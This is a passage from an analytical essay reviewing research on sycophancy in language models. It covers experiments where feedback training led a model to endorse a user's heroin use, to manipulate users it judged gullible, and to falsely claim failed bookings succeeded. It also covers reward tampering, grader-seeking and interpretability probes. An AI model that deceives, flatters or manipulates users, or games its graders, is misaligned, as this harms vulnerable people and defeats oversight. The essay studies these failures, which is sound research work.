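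These results do not easily extend to flattery, because the models were seeking a verdict on completed work and the researchers found no comparable growth in sensitivity to users. On coding style, the late versions sided with the grader more strongly than the early ones did, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of the user, the company's leaders or European law. When the documents set users against the leaders or the law, the results changed comparatively little over training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments, yet rely on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat.

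### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested flattery more directly by rewarding a model for pleasing simulated users who wanted different things. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

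In one setting, users described problems such as addiction or violent anger to the model as if it were a therapist. Some users, whom the paper calls gameable, gave high ratings to replies that endorsed what they were tempted to do. For example, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether he could take a little heroin before a critic's visit. After training on such users, the model told him it was a great idea.

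The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users gameable. Notes supplied with each conversation described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and the model learned to tell them apart. In a pair of conversations written as an illustration, a restaurant owner named Mateo admitted shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as easily influenced, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

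The average ratings show how differently the two kinds of training worked out:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2 per cent gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Williams and colleagues ran further experiments with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, removing the notes to make the two harder to tell apart. In one version, the opening messages differed only subtly. In another they were identical, so the model had to judge from how the user responded. It still gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

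Standard tests of sycophancy mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Williams and colleagues used two tests from Sharma and colleagues, one on quiz questions and the other on comments about users' work. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored 0.13 on the first and 0.30 on the second, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 before training. Neither test contains the cues that had identified gameable users, so the tests did not trigger the behaviour the model had learned. Adding ordinary safety data to training on gameable users even lowered the scores, to 0.06 and 0.24, but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

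### A goal or a learned condition

A model may flatter only the users who reward flattery because it has learned a condition, such as "if the notes suggest a dependent person, endorse what he wants to do". This looks calculating, but it doesn't require intent, just as a thermostat needs none to behave differently in warm and cold rooms.

One variant of the experiment makes this reading more plausible. The only difference between the two kinds of user was that gameable ones liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to treat the two differently even faster than it had learned to recognise gullible users. Nothing in ordinary writing suggests that people who like red prefer to hear that their vices are fine, so the model must have learned the link from the ratings. A model that wanted approval could have learned the link as a fact and used it, but a bare association between red and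 endorsement would produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the trained model that people who like red now value frankness, and seeing whether it becomes frank with them before any retraining.

The second row of the table is better evidence of a habit. Before training, the model pleased the independent users fairly well. After training on gameable users alone, it endorsed bad behaviour with everyone, and the independent users' ratings fell to 1.4, even though the notes still described them as independent. Someone seeking approval should notice the difference between the two kinds of user, as the ambitious adviser does when he meets a new patron. The model may still have been seeking approval but had learned from training that everybody likes to be indulged.

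In another setting, the model's behaviour resembled a search for new means of winning approval. Users asked it to book tickets, but the booking system always failed. Users rated the model poorly if it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, warning one film-goer that subtitles can be tiring. Training continued with this filter in place, so selection among the model's replies is enough to explain the change, even though an ambitious adviser might well change tactics in the same way if the ruler banned open compliments.

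The behaviour that carried over to new settings without further training is more informative. The researchers trained one model to advise users who were undecided about something risky, such as skipping their medication. In this simulation, users who took the risk enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The first reply therefore got credit for later approval, as Butlin's test for a goal requires. When the researchers gave this model booking requests, which it had not been trained on, it consistently lied that the bookings had succeeded. Its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model and 8.3 for the model trained on bookings.

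A general wish to please would explain this well, but it should have carried over between other settings too. The model trained on bookings did no better than the original at giving risky advice, and slightly worse with gameable users in the therapy setting. A model trained to agree with users' politics also did slightly worse than the original on bookings. A set of habits, some broader than others, fits this uneven pattern better than a single aim. When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning first, they found some apparent strategy, but more striking was reasoning distorted to justify the behaviour that training had rewarded. That is closer to the agreeable adviser who has convinced himself that the plan is good than to one who is seeking approval.

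All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the gameable ones were unusually consistent, since they gave good ratings only to endorsement. The results show what training on approval can do to a small model when its incentives are that clear.

### From flattery to tampering

A model that wanted approval or a high score would do best, given the chance, to change the score itself. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether language models might progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the study led models through a carefully designed series of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases. The progression can therefore happen, but training in flattery and lesser tricks seldom led to it. This is some evidence against a strong general wish for reward in those models, although a model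 might want reward and fail to see how to tamper with it.

Researchers who studied cheating instead of flattery found stronger effects. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) reported that models that learned to exploit faulty rewards on some tasks also did so on others. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. They used invented documents in which the grader and another authority preferred different styles of Python code, then measured how far each model's style shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences, though the size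 of the effect varies greatly between models. These results don't establish that learning to agree with users has the same effect.

### When the user cannot see the answer

An experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, closely resembles the sealed letter. They tested two recent models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. The user then claimed that a plausible wrong answer was right. In one condition, the researchers told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find out what it was.

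The user's claim moved the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount whether or not their answers were private. In both conditions, the prompt stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. A model that deferred only to earn a better score therefore had no reason to defer in either condition, and a model that deferred only to please the user had no reason to defer in private.

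The researchers checked whether the models had simply ignored the instructions. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also had the models choose between an option worth 0.8 points only if the user received the reply and one worth 0.4 points regardless, so the better choice depended on who would receive it. The checks showed that the models understood the condition and could use it when it affected the score.

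Something other than approval may explain the deference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models generally revise their answers in response to claims in the prompt, and give the user's claim more weight than it deserves. The models they tested accepted wrong answers from professors, textbooks and look-up tools more often than they accepted wrong answers from the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. An adviser like this would repeat the ruler's mistake about the size of the enemy's army even in a sealed letter, because he had believed the ruler, not because he was agreeable or ambitious.

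The user's opinion had more influence than that of a friend or another person without credentials. That extra influence is the part most likely to come from a habit of pleasing users or a motive to please them.

Evidence from inside two small open models supports the explanation by credulity. The researchers looked for the weights that contributed most to deference to users and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions. The models then deferred less to users, as intended, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. (Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two mechanisms are related but not identical.)

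This also complicates comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Opus 5 may therefore look much less flattering partly because it resists suggestions from any source, even when they are correct.

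One result does not fit the idea that models weigh users' claims as evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7 per cent of the time on average. In any model, the rate differed by no more than 4.4 per cent between users who claimed to be beginners in the subject and those who claimed to be advanced. An adviser who treated opinions as evidence would give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's, but a flatterer need not, because beginners like agreement as much as experts do.

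Tone can affect sycophancy much more than expertise does. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement 93 per cent of the time when the prompt is framed casually, 5 per cent when it is framed neutrally and 2 per cent when it is framed as coming from an expert. *SyPS* (2026) finds that sycophancy depends on social cues, including signs that the user is distressed or wants validation. A model that pursued approval would respond to such cues, but so would one that had learned to be agreeable in friendly conversations. If the same model responded strongly to a casual tone but not at all to whether anyone would read its answer, that would suggest a learned habit. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show that any one model behaves this way.

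### How much a null result can show

A null result is weaker evidence against a motive than a positive result would be for one. A model told that the user won't see its answer might understand this without believing it. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training documents partly for this reason, since a model that reads about a grader's preference in the prompt may conclude that it is being tested. In one example they give, GPT-5.5 reached that conclusion and wrote its code to suit the user. The choice between two options in the private grader experiment doesn't rule out disbelief, because a model can follow the stated rules of a game without believing them. The model might also keep agreeing out of habit.

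Suppose, using invented figures, that for such reasons a model that wants approval would defer less in private only 60 per cent of the time. A model that doesn't want approval would do so 15 per cent of the time, perhaps because the mention of a factual grader makes it more careful. If we start with even odds, a drop in deference raises the probability of a motive to 80 per cent, and no drop lowers it to 32 per cent. The null result from four models should make us more doubtful that they defer on facts to win approval, but it doesn't rule this out.

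It is also weak evidence about praise. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested only single-letter answers to factual questions, and the weights that supported deference had no consistent effect on excessive praise or validation. In the test of comments on users' work, the Llama model that Williams and colleagues started with was much more positive about an argument, poem or solution when the user claimed to have written it. When the user denied writing it, the comments were about as positive as when the user didn't mention the author. So praise can depend on whether the user has a stake in the work.

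But ordinary courtesy would have the same effect, since polite people are gentler with a poem's author than with a stranger who found it. A better test would always make the user the author but vary whether he will read the comments, for instance by sending them only to an editor deciding whether to publish. If the model became more critical when only the editor would read them, even when the editor wanted encouraging comments, that would be evidence that it had been praising the work to please the author. If it praised the work just as warmly, it would be behaving like the agreeable adviser with his sealed letter.

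## Does the model hold back a different judgement?

The classic flatterer thinks the ruler's war plan is poor and calls it brilliant. But whether a flatterer holds back his real judgement is a separate question from whether he wants something. The ambitious adviser may have come to admire the plan, since sincere praise is more convincing, and he then flatters for gain while meaning what he says. The agreeable adviser may see that the plan will fail and praise it only to avoid a quarrel. And if the ruler keeps the men who sound most enthusiastic, he may end up with advisers who really are enthusiastic and who mislead him as badly as liars would, even though they hide nothing.

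Whether a model defers to please the user is also a separate question from whether it accepts his claim. Models still defer on factual questions when researchers tell them that the user will never see the answer, which suggests that they are not doing it to please him. This result does not show whether they accept his claim or only repeat it.

### What can happen to the model's estimate

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 90 per cent when simply asked for the capital of Australia. A user then says he thinks it is Sydney, and the model agrees. The model's internal estimate may now favour Sydney, or it may still favour Canberra while something else in the model determines the reply. The model has a different judgement to hold back only in the second case.

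On a harder question, the model may never have had a settled estimate, in which case a slight push is enough to change its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) studies this by having a model choose among four options, then suggesting a wrong fifth option and asking whether it would switch. The paper attributes much of the switching to the model's uncertainty before the suggestion. Uncertainty cannot explain all of it, though, because assistants also give up answers they held firmly.

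*Believed but Not Said* (2026) asked models that had taken part in group discussions for their own view instead of the group's conclusion. The models kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1 per cent of cases. This looks like a change of estimate, but the models gave these private answers after reading the same discussion, so whatever distorted their public replies could have distorted the private ones too.

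### Reading the answer layer by layer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each adding to an internal state. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to the state at an earlier layer. This shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

*When Truth Is Overridden* reports lens results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In the first ten layers, the model favoured no option, whether or not the user had given an opinion. The two conditions separated between layers 16 and 19. The model came to favour the correct answer when the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer when they had given one.

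In the measurements, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer once the prompt contained the user's opinion. This is closer to a changed estimate than to a suppressed one, although the paper's title implies that a correct judgement forms and the opinion then overrides it.

A model may change its estimate without good reason. Whether a prompt says "I believe" or "they believe" is no evidence about the answer, but models agreed more often with "I believe", by 13.6 per cent on average, even when the prompts claimed the same expertise for both speakers.

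The researchers also tried to establish cause by copying the internal state at one layer from a run without the opinion into a run with it. In Llama this reduced agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. But they made the swap at Llama's last layer, where swapping the states is almost the same as swapping the answers, so the results reveal little about how the opinion had its effect.

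The logit lens can also miss a suppressed answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied models that gave in to other AI agents rather than to a user. They first tested whether they could read an answer that they knew the model was suppressing. A coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the reported letter and the model's own were known to differ. At the layer they had chosen in advance, their reading ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Failing to find the correct answer when a model gives another one is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

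Ni and Zou then looked for an unspoken premise. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the church is in Spain, which nobody mentions. Scripted agents unanimously gave a wrong answer such as Rome. When the model gave in, the researchers searched its internal state for Spain, using the logit lens and a refined version that allows for how each layer usually affects the output. They scored how often the original link, in this case Spain, appeared among a lens's top 100 words, minus the rate for an unrelated link.

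With the refined lens, the score was 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 in Gemma-4-E4B. With the logit lens, it was 0.06 or less. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.03, but 0.25 when the researchers hid its earlier answer from it. So a model can answer "Rome" while it still represents Spain. Three of the four models also represented the link behind the other agents' answer, so they had information supporting both answers. Ni and Zou therefore call what they found a premise rather than a belief.

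### When is a signal a judgement?

The program that read the board from Othello-GPT's activations was a probe, and researchers can train similar probes to read whether a statement is true. A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Only an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations, can show that the information affects the output.

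Ni and Zou's results show why both are necessary. Strengthening the representation of the original link made the two Qwen models return to their first answer. It didn't do this in Gemma, even though the link was about as easy to read there as in the larger Qwen model.

A courier may carry a sealed report on the enemy's strength that anyone could open and read, but what it says is not his judgement unless it guides what he does. Likewise, before we say that a model is holding back the judgement that Canberra is the capital, we should want evidence that this judgement guides its other answers. If the model agrees with a user that the capital is Sydney, but then sends him to Canberra to see parliament, it is still using its old estimate. We should also want evidence that the estimate would have determined the model's reply about the capital if nothing had overruled it.

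*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* provides part of this evidence. The researchers compared replies that agree with a user who says 18 − 12 is 5 and replies that agree with a user who says it is 6. Both kinds of reply only repeat the user's number. The researchers used differences in the model's average activations to derive a direction for each kind of agreement and another for replies that praised the user.

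In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1 point. The model therefore does not have a single habit of agreeing with claims whether they are true or false.

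This does not yet show that the model holds back a different judgement. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer, and without intervention it almost never agreed with a wrong claim. Most of the sycophantic examples must therefore have been replies that the model would not have produced on its own. The difference in its activations may show only that it recognises a false sum when it reads one. On harder questions, where the model agreed with users' misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time, the researchers could still steer the two kinds of agreement separately, though less cleanly. They did not divide praise into deserved and undeserved, so their results cannot show whether a model rates an essay lower than its praise suggests.

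Pandey (2026) concludes in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that the 12 open models studied register a user's error and agree anyway. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. In these models, many of the heads that respond most to a user's false opinion also respond most to false statements presented on their own. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

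The experiment is good evidence that the heads help a model resist false claims, but weaker evidence about what happens when the model gives in. It mainly compares prompts containing a wrong opinion with prompts containing a right one, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma corrected the user in 72 per cent of cases, so the signal could have been strong in those and faint in the 28 per cent where it agreed. To find out, we would need to measure the signal only in the cases where the model agreed. Pandey also explicitly draws no conclusion about conscious knowledge or intent.

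### Where the replications disagree

If a model represents its sycophantic answers as false in the same way as other falsehoods, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements should detect them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that such probes fail to do so in Llama 3.3 70B, though they transfer well between several other kinds of truth. They transfer better to sycophancy in base models, so post-training seems to separate sycophantic falsehoods from other falsehoods. The model may no longer represent the sycophantic answer as false, or it may represent its falsity differently. Pandey had more success training probes on sycophancy and testing them on other falsehoods. These probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models (0.5 is chance), but only 0.61 in the smallest model tested.

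Another result suggests that a model's knowledge and its deference are partly separate. When Genadi and colleagues pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with truth, its answers became more accurate, but it abandoned them under pressure about as often as before. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with sycophancy made it abandon fewer answers.

Some probes for sycophancy may detect the act of giving in rather than a truth the model is suppressing. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on conversations in which a model gave in over a fact, then tested them on conversations in which it gave in over an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. The opinions had no agreed right answer, so the probe was probably detecting something common to both kinds of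 giving in. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.61, so the two kinds look more distinct in that model. Baez and colleagues warn that incidental differences between their datasets could have affected the results.

Models that reason in writing also differ from one another. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares how well a model's activations and its written reasoning reveal a move towards the user's wrong answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the activations were more informative by 15.2 points. In Falcon-H1R, the text was more informative by 8.7 points, so a reader could see much of the change in the model's written reasoning.

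### Both sides of one quarrel

Much advice concerns questions with no correct answer, so researchers can't look for one in the model's activations. They can still test whether the model sticks to one view. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had sided with the poster in every case. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, then asked 11 models to judge the two versions separately, answering only with the forum's labels for "at fault" and "not at fault".

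On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of the pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her that she knows nothing. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story.

The design allows for a model with stricter or looser morals than Reddit's. Such a model might disagree with the forum, but if its verdicts reflected a settled opinion about who was in the wrong, it would side with the same person both times. The results therefore count against a stable opinion behind the verdicts.

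Telling both parties to a quarrel that they are right does not establish deceit. A deceitful adviser who tells each of two feuding generals that he is right has formed a view of the feud and hides it from one of them. Cheng and colleagues did not look for a hidden view, and a model could clear both parties without having one. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) holds that favouring both users requires inconsistent moral judgements. That would follow if both users' accounts gave the same facts with the same emphasis. But people leave out what embarrasses them, so an honest judge who heard only one side of each quarrel might often side with the speaker.

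General leniency could produce a similar figure. A model that ignored the story and answered "not at fault" 70 per cent of the time would clear both parties in 49 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). It would also blame both in 9 per cent, whereas a model that always sided with the user would never blame both.

Cheng and colleagues' attempt to reduce sycophancy helps separate these explanations. They rewrote the prompts in the third person, so the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The table shows how often three models cleared both sides, and how often they emotionally validated both.

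| Model | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person | Validated both, first person | Validated both, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The verdicts hardly changed, so one-sided stories or general leniency probably explain most of the double acquittals in these models. The sympathy fell sharply, which suggests that it depended on whom the model was addressing.

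### Indifference to truth

An adviser may also praise a plan without having considered whether it is any good. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this sort of talk bullshit in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Bullshit*, he defined it as speech produced with indifference to truth. The speaker presents himself as passing on information, but his real aim is to influence his audience.

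Liang and colleagues propose a measure of such indifference:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, *y* is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. An honest speaker's claims follow his estimates, so his index is near 0. A consistent liar's index is also near 0, because he has to keep track of the truth to reverse it.

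Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. When talking to users, it calls 90 per cent of the likely statements true, but also 70 per cent of the unlikely ones. The correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 0.25, and the index is 0.75.

Liang and colleagues tested how training affects this in a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after preference training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had information that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When it had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The index rose by about 0.29, and the model's estimates changed much less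 than its claims.

That pattern also fits a model that is holding back its judgement, and the index cannot distinguish the two explanations. An adviser might know exactly which plans are good but praise only those the ruler likes. If the ruler's preferences are unrelated to merit, the adviser's claims are uncorrelated with his estimates and his index is 1. An adviser who had never considered the plans' merits could also score 1. The measure of "internal belief" is also indirect, since it comes from the model's answer to another question.

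Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu reject the description for a different reason. They maintain that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and they define its bullshit by its designers' intentions. Calling a model indifferent to the truth raises a similar problem, because indifference seems to require a mind that could care. A compass next to a magnet gives readings that have little to do with north, but nobody would call it indifferent to the truth.

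Liang and colleagues reply that a model has an "effective belief", meaning how it represents reality, and an "effective intent", meaning which outcomes it prioritises. This is a reasonable as-if explanation, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that the model has a mind. Michael Hicks and colleagues offer a more modest category, "soft bullshit", which requires a lack of concern for truth but no hidden agenda. It suits a language model better, as long as we take the lack of concern to be the mere absence of an attitude, as with the compass. Preference training weakened the link between the shop assistant's estimates and its claims, whether or not the assistant was capable of caring about the truth.
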